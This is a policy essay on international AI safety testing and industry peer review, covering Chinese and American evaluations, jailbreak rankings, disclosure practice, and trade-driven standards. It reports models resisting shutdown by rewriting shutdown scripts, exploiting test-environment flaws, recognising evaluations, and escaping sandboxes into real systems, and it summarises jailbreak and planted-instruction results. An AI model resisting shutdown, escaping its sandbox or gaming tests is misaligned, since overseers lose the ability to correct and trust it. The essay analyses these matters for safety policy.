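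CAICT's choice of topics has also changed. Its 2025 report acknowledged that foreign evaluations tended to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones concentrated on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority and did not discuss biological or nuclear risks. In 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and entered real systems. By October CAICT had run its own tests to reproduce this behaviour. Hu Naying, a CAICT official, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. The companies' disclosures seem to have changed what a Chinese government institute tests for, without a foreign institute asking it to.

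### When a rival government runs the test

Results from a rival government are harder for a developer to accept. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read.

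CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded weights, without the filter used on DeepSeek's service. This fairly tests what an attacker can do with an open-weight model, but not what an ordinary user of the company's app would see. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 had shown how much the filter matters under attack. A developer that reads only the headline figure may conclude that the testers chose the conditions to embarrass it.

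The way the American government announced the results gave DeepSeek more reason for suspicion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented them as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A company is unlikely to treat a report as technical advice when the government that published it is also telling customers to buy from the company's competitors.

Other American proposals tie testing even more closely to that competition. A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. That would warn American users quickly but leave the developer almost no time to respond. The Chinese journal 文化纵横 published a translation with an introduction that called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking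 and urged readers to be critical.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which the United States later spent billions of dollars removing. It also warns that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The concern is reasonable because a hidden backdoor could escape a standard test. But if American officials would distrust even a good test result, a Chinese developer gains little by cooperating with them.

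Chinese officials have responded with similar accusations. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, of China's internet regulator, accused unnamed countries of fabricating test reports to smear other countries' technology, according to Taiyuan News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). But in the same briefing she treated recent accounts of models escaping their test environments as real and called for vigilance. Several of those accounts came from the American companies whose models were involved, and a company's admission against its own interest is easier to believe than a competitor's accusation.

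Americans have reasons to distrust Chinese tests too. CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes China's technology industry, and Concordia now takes money from a company its monitor rates. Testers can reduce this problem by including models from their own country. Concordia compared V4 Pro with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI, so readers can check whether the same test reveals faults in all of them. Testers can also let a laboratory in another country repeat part of the work. Hu's article calls for countries to share testing methods and explore joint evaluations, so the idea has some support inside CAICT.

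### Which weaknesses developers have fixed

The clearest examples of fixes came after private reports. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. This was an ordinary security error rather than a flaw in a model, but it shows that a Chinese developer will act on a foreign warning when the problem is specific and harms the developer too.

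Britain's AI Security Institute has influenced the safeguards on American models in the same way. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change its software or retrain its filters. Anthropic said that a jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than block only that attack. These are strong cases because the developers named the foreign tester and described what they changed. They had also given the testers unusual access, and they could repair their own services without asking users to do anything.

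A developer cannot repair an open-weight model in this way after releasing it. Moonshot, for example, introduced limits on hacking ability only in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone who had downloaded K3 could keep using the model that the British and American testers had criticised.

DeepSeek's record is more ambiguous. Concordia AI found that version 0813 of V4 Pro was substantially safer than version 0424. It was less able to manipulate people covertly and more likely to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely to avoid it than the other models were. Its dangerous capabilities remained below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

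The new version was still weak against determined attackers. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails, protections added around a model, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, but only for services that include them.

These improvements came after CAISI criticised DeepSeek's weak resistance to jailbreaks, so American influence could explain them. Chinese regulation, pressure from business customers or the company's own experience could equally explain them, and no citation or testimony supports any of these explanations. The commission is firmer evidence of a change in practice, because DeepSeek agreed to let an outsider publish unfavourable results. But the report appeared about fifteen weeks after the date in the model's label, so it probably did not affect the decision to release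 that version.

Companies often do not respond to publicity about their safety practices. xAI, already criticised in the AI Safety Index, is one example. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI found that an attacker could reliably break the safeguards of the company's Grok 4.5 for less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as cheap to break, although Google had answered the index's survey and earned a much better grade. A company's willingness to answer questions is therefore a poor guide to how strong its safeguards are.

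### Ranking in public or warning in private

A public ranking influences a developer mainly through its customers and reputation. FAR.AI's ranking is useful because it measures something buyers can understand, which is how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions, which makes it hard for a competitor to argue that better protection is impossible. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard of defences that other developers already use, so a low-ranked company can see what to do next.

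But a safety ranking puts less pressure on developers if their customers choose models for other reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, none of which a poor safety ranking changes. A poor ranking may matter more to a developer trying to sell agents to banks than to one that gives its weights away.

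Companies may also train their models to do well on a ranking's questions. Gray Swan, an American security company, tries to prevent this in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by keeping the questions private, though it publishes every result. But a developer then cannot reproduce a bad result, and may dismiss a score it cannot check if it already distrusts foreign testers. Gray Swan could send the developer a few of the conversations in which its model failed, perhaps with the dangerous details removed, without revealing the whole test.

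Private feedback can include those details. A tester can show a developer the jailbreak that worked, which would be irresponsible to publish while the weakness remained. Private feedback also spares the developer public embarrassment, which is partly why nuclear operators keep their peer reviews confidential. However, developers can easily ignore private reports, and users stay exposed without knowing it. CAICT's anonymous results have this problem, since outsiders can't see whether the two high-risk coding models improved.

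Testers can publish some results without ranking companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts the best performance so far in each area. It shows, for example, that models' hacking ability rose from apprentice level in 2023 to some expert-level tasks in 2025. Governments can see from this how quickly a danger is growing, but it gives no particular company a reason to change.

A tester who finds a weakness should usually warn the developer first and publish later, on a date fixed in advance. This gives the developer a chance to fix the problem, and users eventually learn about it whether or not it is fixed. The tester should publish sooner if people are already exploiting the weakness and users could protect themselves if they knew about it.

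### Models that recognise a test

All of these arrangements assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than usual. It may also treat the situation as fiction and do something it would not do for a real user. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

When Concordia AI tested V4 Pro on two common benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, the model often showed awareness that it was being evaluated, and Concordia AI advised caution in interpreting the results. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Both figures are worrying if the model believed the shutdown was real, but less so if it thought it was taking part in a familiar test.

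Comparing runs in which a model mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't can show how much test awareness matters. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 40 of 100 runs, and its written reasoning mentions a possible test in 70 of them. If 35 of the 40 failures occurred in those 70 runs, the model resisted half the time when it mentioned a test but only 5 times in 30 when it did not. The overall rate of 40% would then overstate the danger in ordinary use. The opposite pattern would be more alarming because it would suggest that the model behaves well mainly when it treats the situation as a test. This check is imperfect because a model may treat a situation as a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

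Models can distort results in other ways too. A model looks less capable than it is if it refuses to attempt a hacking exercise, and more capable if it finds the answers online. Concordia checked its logs for both problems and found that V4 Pro tended to look for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, though it seldom found an exact shortcut.

Joint testing makes some of these problems easier to find, because a model may recognise one institute's test but not another's. Testers can also base scenarios on records of real use, with private information removed, and check whether the model behaves as it did in earlier tests. Before doing this, they should not tell a foreign developer that its model would resist shutdown in practice because it did so in a test, or that the model is safe because it did not resist.

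### How to run a useful exercise

Suppose testers in Singapore, Britain and China want to compare how well new open-weight models refuse to help with cyber attacks after users have modified them. They should first agree on how the answer would be used and on a narrow question, because a broad one such as "How safe are Chinese models?" invites a political argument. They could ask, "How much does it cost to remove this model's refusals?" That can be answered for American, Chinese and French models, and a developer can use the answer to decide whether to release the model's weights.

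The testers should then share their methods before anyone has results. They need to agree on the languages, the number of attempts, the budget for each attack, who grades the answers, and whether to include guardrails. They should also decide how to treat runs in which the model mentions a test. A trial on an older model would reveal misunderstandings with little effort. The participants can keep dangerous questions private but should show one another harmless examples of the same difficulty. A written, dated plan makes it harder for any of them to change the rules to suit a result.

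Before publishing results, testers should notify each developer privately, with enough detail to reproduce the failure and a fixed publication date. For an online service, a few weeks' notice may be enough. For an open-weight model, the developer has to receive the notice before it releases the weights, so it must first agree to give testers early access. The testers should publish the developer's reply alongside the results, and should publish the results even if the developer doesn't reply.

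Finally, they should test again after a fixed interval, perhaps three months, and after any major update. Hu recommends a similar cycle of testing, feedback, correction and retesting, with a new assessment whenever an agent gains new tools or wider permissions. The second round has to use the same measure as the first. For example, FAR.AI's dollar cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with Gray Swan's finding that attacks on the later Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about 6% of the time. The testers should also add some questions the developer has never seen.

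A retest can show that a model improved, but not why. To help find the cause, testers could report minor weaknesses to some developers earlier than to similar ones, then compare their progress. When a weakness is serious, testers should warn every affected developer at once and give up the comparison.

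## Peer review inside an industry association

An institute that tests a foreign model loses little if the developer ignores its findings, but another company in the same industry may lose a great deal. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, China suspended approval of new nuclear plants. Nuclear operators therefore have a reason to care how well foreign companies run their reactors.

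Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, and his co-author Li argue in a study accepted for publication in January 2026 that international industry associations helped make nuclear power, aviation and chemical production safer in China. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, Ding said that much of the important work on nuclear and aviation safety went through industry associations, although people often assume great powers cooperate mainly through their governments. He also acknowledged that self-regulation is sometimes only a public-relations exercise.

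### How a reputation collective works

Passengers, voters and regulators usually can't judge how careful a particular company is, so when one company has a serious accident, they trust the whole industry less. Even a careful company therefore has to worry about the company most likely to have the next accident.

Suppose an industry has ten companies, and an accident at any one would cost each company $100 million in lost orders and new restrictions. One company has a 10% chance of an accident each year. A $20 million annual programme could halve that chance, which would save every company an average of $5 million a year. No company would pay for the programme alone, but the ten together would save $50 million a year, so they would all be better off if an association charged each of them $2 million a year to fund it.

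A reputation collective is an association that acts on this reasoning. According to Ding and Li, it admits laggards, compares its members in private, and pays to help those that do badly. They contrast it with a certification club, which sets a standard and reserves membership benefits for firms that meet it. The environmental management standard ISO 14001 is a well-known example.

| | Certification club | Reputation collective |
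|---|---|---|
| Who shares the reputation | Certified firms, which want buyers to tell them apart from the rest | Every firm in the industry, including those that never joined |
| Where the pressure comes from | Buyers who can see the certificate | Peers who can see one another's results |
| What happens to weak firms | They stay out until they meet the standard | They join early and get help |

A club needs publicity because a certificate is useless if nobody sees it. A reputation collective depends more on confidentiality, since plant managers may show a visiting engineer faults that they would hide from customers. But confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a working collective from the public-relations exercise that Ding mentioned.

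### Nuclear power

Ding and Li's best evidence comes from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. WANO sends experienced staff from other operators to watch a plant at work and compare it with good practice elsewhere. The plant receives their findings in confidence.

Between 2016 and 2018, Chinese plants took part in 29 peer-review activities of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) but received only three missions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. The counts may not be comparable, since some of the WANO activities may have been smaller than a full IAEA mission. Even so, WANO had far more frequent contact with Chinese plants than the IAEA did.

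The number of Chinese safety indicators above WANO's top-quartile mark has nearly doubled since 2008. But China has also built dozens of reactors since then, and new reactors may score better than old ones whoever inspects them. Ding and Li connect WANO's work to a five-year plan at Qinshan, mainland China's first nuclear power plant. A plant's own plan is better evidence of influence than a national average, because investigators can compare the plan with what the plant did.

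### Aviation

Incidents in Chinese aviation fell by about 85% between 1994 and 2008, from 183.3 to 28.4 per million flight hours. Ding and Li link part of this improvement to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, and its operational safety audits. But IATA introduced the audits in 2003, so they cannot explain any improvement before then.

IATA set up a $3 million fund to help airlines that needed to improve, as the theory of reputation collectives predicts. But it also made passing the audit a condition of membership. Twenty-one airlines left, and seven later returned.

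IATA was therefore a certification club as well as a reputation collective, and the threat of exclusion may partly explain its influence on members. Yue and Ingram argue in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that firms with a shared reputation can regulate themselves if their association has effective sanctions and can exclude members. Their case is the New York Clearing House Association, through which the city's banks settled payments with one another. Losing access to this service would have hurt a bank immediately, so the association could make demands of its members.

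An association can admit laggards and help them improve, yet still exclude those that fail to meet its standard. IATA helped airlines prepare for its standard and then enforced it. As a result, it lost influence over the 14 airlines that never rejoined, some of which may have needed its help most.

### Chemicals

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, soon after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Companies that join promise to improve their safety and environmental practices. Ding and Li report that accidents in China's chemical industry became less frequent, but two of the worst came late in the period. In 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin left 173 people dead or missing. In 2019, an explosion at a chemical plant in Jiangsu province killed 78.

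A fall in accidents is therefore not enough to show that an industry has reduced the chance of a disaster. Minor accidents and disasters can have different causes, and disasters are too rare for a few years without one to prove much. The Tianjin warehouse also belonged to a logistics company, and an association of chemical producers had little influence over how such a company stored its goods. China has thousands of small chemical firms but only a handful of nuclear operators.

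Evidence from the United States is more discouraging. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that chemical companies in Responsible Care were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At that time the programme had no serious penalty for members that did little, which supports Yue and Ingram's point about sanctions.

### What three chosen cases can establish

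Ding and Li chose industries in which an international association was active and safety improved. Such cases would exist even if associations had no effect, because safety can improve for other reasons. To estimate the effect of associations, a researcher would also need industries where an association was active and safety did not improve, and industries that became safer without one.

Chinese coal mining is an obvious comparison. Deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by the late 2010s, according to official figures. The usual explanation is that the government closed thousands of small mines and enforced its rules more strictly, with no foreign peer review comparable to WANO's. The Chinese state can evidently make a dangerous industry much safer by itself, so it may also be mainly responsible for the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation.

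Ding and Li's cases have domestic explanations of this kind. Chinese aviation regulators became more demanding, and airlines replaced old Soviet-built jets with newer aircraft. Ding and Li did not interview Chinese practitioners, who could have said whether a plant or airline changed a procedure because of foreign peers or because a regulator ordered it. Without their testimony, the evidence for peer influence depends heavily on the Qinshan plan.

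The study shows that Chinese operators, many of them state-owned, repeatedly let foreign competitors and peers examine sensitive facilities. It also makes the proposed mechanism plausible, since the associations did compare members and offer help. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the associations, or whether a similar association would work in another industry, such as AI.

Researchers could better judge whether WANO's reviews improved Chinese plants by comparing plants it reviewed early with similar plants it reviewed later. If plants improved soon after their reviews, and mostly in the areas the reviewers had criticised, new equipment or national regulation would be a less likely explanation. But WANO would have to share its findings, and operators accept the reviews partly because it keeps those findings private.

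### Do AI developers share a reputation?

A recent episode suggests that one American developer's accident can become its competitors' problem too, at least in part. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. By 15 September OpenAI had confirmed it was developing an industry standards body with two of its main competitors, amid rising public fear of AI, according to a Straits Times report, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes the break-in as one of the events that made the project more urgent.

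The reputation is less clearly shared across borders. When the American government published its tests of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary cited the results as a reason to avoid foreign AI. A failure at a Chinese developer can therefore help an American one win customers, at least if buyers blame China and not AI. An American failure could likewise help Chinese developers in China. This gives developers little reason to spend money helping foreign rivals.

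How much one developer's accident hurts the others probably depends most on its size. If someone gets a chatbot to give one dangerous answer, mostly its developer's reputation suffers. If someone used any developer's model to cause an epidemic, governments would probably restrict all developers. WANO and Responsible Care each began after companies learned from a catastrophe how much they could suffer for someone else's mistake. AI companies have had no accident on that scale, so the case for helping a foreign developer that lags on safety still depends largely on predicting one.

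Chinese developers probably share a reputation more with each other than with American developers, because foreign buyers and officials often discuss "Chinese models" as a group. If criminals misuse one company's open weights, customers abroad may avoid the other Chinese companies too. A Chinese association would therefore have more reason than an international one to help Chinese developers that lag on safety, and foreign developers might do better to support its work than to recruit its members into their own association.

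### Making incidents comparable

Peer review also depends on fair comparisons. Airlines can report incidents per million flight hours, and one flight hour is roughly like another. AI developers have no equivalent unit. If one developer records 12 cases of an agent leaving its sandbox in 4 million tasks, and another records 3 in 200,000 tasks, the first has more escapes but a lower rate, at 3 per million tasks compared with 15. Even these rates could mislead, since the second developer may have given its agents harder tasks or watched them more closely.

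In a technical report on safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists several reasons why AI is harder to assess than nuclear power or aviation. A general-purpose model has a vast number of uses, unlike a reactor, which has one main use. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from past component failures, but AI developers rely more on expert judgement. AI developers also have to plan for deliberate misuse, whereas aviation safety is mostly about unintended failures.

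Peer reviewers would have to limit who could read a description of a successful jailbreak, because it is also a set of instructions. There is less need to restrict a description of how a valve failed, which helps other operators and is of little use to anyone else.

Companies do agree on some of the risks to look for. According to the same report, every Forum member's framework covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and unintended autonomous behaviour.

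Developers define the thresholds in their frameworks differently. Meta sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk according to the catastrophe they could enable in a particular kind of release. Google uses "critical capability levels", which identify abilities that could be dangerous without further safeguards. Two companies could therefore test identical models and report results that nobody can compare.

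They also disagree about what to measure risk against. A company can use a fixed historical standard, or it can count only the risk its model adds to that of models already available. The Forum warns that a fixed standard may put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others are careless, while comparing against available models can lead to "risk creep", as the successive open-weight releases discussed earlier could. An association could agree on a fixed date for the comparison, so that no member could use another member's latest release as an excuse.

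A first comparison would have to be narrow. Members could count unauthorised escapes from a sandbox during a standard set of agent tasks, or measure how long a safeguard withstands the same team of attackers. Neither result would measure a company's overall safety, but a laboratory that came last would know what to improve.

### Competition law

Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in separate regional markets, so a visiting engineer learns little that would help a competitor. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers around the world, so a review of an unreleased model could reveal to competitors what the model can do and when the company plans to launch it. Competition law also restricts how far companies can coordinate on such matters.

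The antitrust risk is real, at least in the United States. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit claims a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

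Officials have been unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust protection at the same time. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Their suspicion is understandable, since an agreement to go slower could protect the leading companies from newer ones.

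Peer review doesn't require companies to agree to delay anything. A company can, for example, tell its competitors how an agent escaped from a sandbox. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The question is not settled. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* whether coordinated rollouts needed special protection or fitted within existing law.

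An association can reduce the legal risk by keeping safety reviews separate from discussions of prices, customers and release dates. Its staff could collect the detailed results and give each member only its own score and the range of the other members' scores. If a review finds a dangerous fault in an unreleased model, the developer alone should decide whether to delay the release. These precautions would make the review less useful than an open conversation between engineers, but easier to defend in court.

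### Export controls

Export controls cause more trouble for reviews between the United States and China. WANO reviewers give plants private technical advice, and giving similar advice to a developer on the Entity List may require an American licence. Letting a Chinese reviewer examine an unreleased American model would raise similar questions, as the temporary order against Anthropic's models showed.

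Reviewers from a third country could make some visits easier, though they would still have to comply with controls on any American or Chinese technology they carried. For a listed company, the association's safest options are to publish general lessons or refer the company to an expert in its own country.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing the AI industry has to an international safety association. Its technical report lists the four founders, Amazon and Meta as members, but not xAI. All six members are American, and each has a published safety framework.

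According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the association identifies good practices, supports safety research and helps companies share information with governments, academics and others. It focuses on severe risks from weapons and cyber attacks. Member companies fund it through fees and choose representatives for its operating board. The Forum does not lobby. Its current work covers biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and safety frameworks, and it runs a research fund.

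The Forum's stated mandates do not include inspecting members. The technical report mentions voluntary forums where developers can disclose problems to one another. This is a start, but a company that can choose what to disclose will probably leave out what embarrasses it most. In a WANO review, by contrast, visitors can notice problems that the plant's managers have missed.

The Forum has shown that rivals will exchange sensitive operational information when they face a common threat. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor breaches their terms of service by training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The exchange was limited, and people familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the companies were unsure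 how much antitrust guidance allowed them to share, as The Slop's *ai rivals unite against chinese model theft* relays.

The companies could share reports of escaped agents through the arrangements they use to exchange information on distillation. But those arrangements protect members from outsiders, and a collective built around a shared reputation would bring careless outsiders in. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) notes that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities. DeepSeek would therefore have good reason to hesitate before describing its safety failures to an association with OpenAI on its board.

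Others also see the Forum as part of the rivalry. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the exchange as an effort to curb Chinese competitors. In Washington, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) welcomed it as a defence against Chinese theft and called for more explicit government oversight so that the companies could share more. Oversight by the American government would make the Forum seem even less neutral to a Chinese company.

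### Whether a Chinese or European developer could join

The published rules do not exclude foreign companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The firm must publicly acknowledge the risks and disclose how it evaluates and reduces them. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, that it supports outside research and evaluation, and that it will contribute money for at least three years.

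A developer can pass the Forum's capability test without having the most capable model. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The leading Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by less than 12 months on cyber tasks, so if they do as well in other areas, their developers should qualify.

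| Developer | Evidence in favour of admission | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for outside testing | On the Entity List, and had published no framework by July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Paid for an outside assessment that it could not veto | No published framework, and a dispute with OpenAI over distillation |
| Mistral | Signed the Seoul commitments | Had published no full framework by July 2026 |
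| Naver, G42 and Cohere | Published frameworks | Would have to prove frontier capability |

Mistral faces fewer political obstacles to joining the Forum than the Chinese companies do, and it could remove its main obstacle by publishing a framework. Membership might then give it access to safety staff at larger developers. But the Forum would be acting like a certification club, admitting Mistral after it had improved. A reputation collective would admit Mistral now and help it write the framework.

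The Forum could keep its present standard for full members and add a probationary class for companies that want help. A probationary member would agree to a review and a deadline for publishing a framework, but could not advertise its membership until it met the full standard. This would preserve the value of full membership while still helping the weakest companies improve.

### The planned Standards Authority

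Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

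A common format for reporting incidents could solve part of the comparison problem, and certified auditors could examine a company without revealing its secrets to competitors. 李 reports that the authority might work out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, but that its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing body.

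The new authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The comparison is only partly apt, because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. An AI company could decline to join the new authority, and the founders have not explained what the authority could do to members that break its rules.

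Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be among the first companies the association evaluates, though they could come under its standards later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier for competitors that had no part in writing them, especially open-model developers. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum had a broader doubt, telling 李 that companies and officials sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up another organisation.

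The authority would matter to a developer in Paris or Hangzhou mainly if customers or regulators began to ask for its certificate. That pressure, like the pressure from a certification club, could improve safety, but it would do little for a company that lacked the staff to meet the standard.

### A form of peer review that could cross borders

A Chinese company can join an international AI body despite political tension when the subject is less sensitive. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, announced in October 2026 that the Chinese company Ant Group had joined as one of its higher-tier members. The foundation had 305 members less than a year after its launch, but it is not a safety association and does not inspect anyone.

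A safety exchange could start with two national groups instead of one international association. The Frontier Model Forum might collect results from American developers, while the alliance that works with the Chinese testing institute CAICT did the same for Chinese developers. The two groups would first agree on a few incidents to count, how to count them, and which harmless tasks every developer should run. Each group would keep its members' names and technical details at home and send the other only anonymous scores.

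A developer could then see that its agents escaped five times as often as the typical foreign agent, without learning whose agents did better. Its national group could send experts to help, at the other members' expense. The two groups could publish any fixes that were safe to share, so neither would have to give private technical advice to a foreign company. European and Korean developers could join either group or form their own.

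The average of the anonymous scores could rise just because a weak developer dropped out, so the scores alone would not show whether the exchange worked. Each group should also report how many members took part in both rounds, and how many of those that received help improved on the same measure. The group should expel any member that accepts help twice and fixes nothing, and announce the expulsion, so that customers do not mistake membership for evidence of safety.

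## Standards that travel through trade

Customers and regulators abroad can make safety a condition of sale. This gives a developer that wants to sell there a reason to meet a standard its own government never set. If one set of practices is cheaper to run than two, the developer may apply that standard to all its users. Researchers have studied this closely for pollution and privacy rules, and found effects that were often smaller or shorter-lived than proponents expected. There is less evidence on AI, because the European Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026.

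### How one market's rule spreads

The oldest example is California's car emission rules. Many scholars assumed that carmakers would rather build one clean model for the whole United States than a separate one for California, and they called this the California effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the same pattern in European regulation the Brussels effect.

A standard starts to spread through trade when a large market or major buyer requires something that others don't. Exporters change their products to keep that business. Some find that making a second, cheaper version for everyone else isn't worth the trouble, so they sell the changed product everywhere. Exporters that have already paid for the change may also lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors.

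Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* summarises Bradford's conditions for a market's rules to spread through trade. The market must be large, with regulators who can write and enforce rules stricter than those elsewhere. Its customers must be unable to move to another market. A hospital in Lyon can't move to Texas to buy different software, whereas a bank can move its money to a country with looser rules. Finally, it must be hard for companies to make separate versions of the product for different markets.

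Making separate versions of an AI system for different markets costs most when a rule affects an early stage of development. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call this "early forking" in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. It is expensive because the developer has to change something fundamental and then maintain two systems side by side. A rule about training data could require a second training run, while a rule about labelling a chatbot's answers might require only a setting that depends on the user's location.

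Suppose a developer earns $60 million a year in Europe before safety costs. Testing and safeguards that meet the European standard cost $30 million a year, while the basic process it would otherwise use costs $5 million. If it sells the European version everywhere, it loses $10 million in sales outside Europe because some customers dislike the extra refusals and later releases. If it keeps two versions, it avoids that loss but spends $15 million on duplicate training and maintenance. If it leaves Europe, it pays only for the basic process but gives up its European earnings.

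| Annual cost of each choice, in $ millions | One global process | Two versions | Leave Europe | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 40 | 50 | 65 | One global process |
| Splitting costs 2 instead of 15 | 40 | 37 | 65 | Two versions |
| Europe earns the developer 20 instead of 60 | 40 | 50 | 25 | Leave Europe |

The European rule is equally strict in all three cases. A regulator that wants to influence practice abroad should therefore consider how easily developers can confine a requirement to local users, as well as how much safety it would add. A developer with few European customers may also leave the European market rather than meet a requirement that a larger exporter would adopt worldwide.

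### Evidence from environmental certificates

The largest body of evidence is on ISO 14001, the environmental standard cited earlier as an example of a certification club. A factory that adopts it sets up a system for managing its environmental effects and usually pays an outside auditor to certify the system. Some large buyers required certification. Ford and General Motors, for example, announced that their main suppliers would need it by about 2003.

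Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?*, compared the number of certified facilities in 59 countries. They measured how heavily each country exported to places where the standard was already common, and controlled for economic size and other influences. A country one standard deviation above average on this trade measure had about 28.5 more certified facilities than a country one standard deviation below.

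The same difference in the strictness of domestic environmental rules was associated with 142.2 more certified facilities, about five times the effect of trade. Strict domestic rules make certification cheaper because firms already have much of the required system in place. A foreign AI standard may likewise spread fastest among developers whose governments already require something similar, and who therefore need it least.

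This study could not follow countries over time, and its measure of strictness came from a survey of managers. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) later tracked 108 countries over seven years and again found that trade encouraged certification when a country's main export markets had adopted the standard. Exporting to markets that haven't adopted the standard gives firms no such reason to seek certification.

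One exception is the chemical industry, where Delmas and Montiel (2008) found that trade had no significant effect on companies' adoption of ISO 14001 in 113 countries between 2000 and 2003. Adoption was higher where companies had experience with similar programmes, such as Responsible Care, and where governments and non-governmental organisations supported the standard. However, Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019) reviewed 20 years of research on the question in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* They found substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, but exporting still had an effect after they corrected for it.

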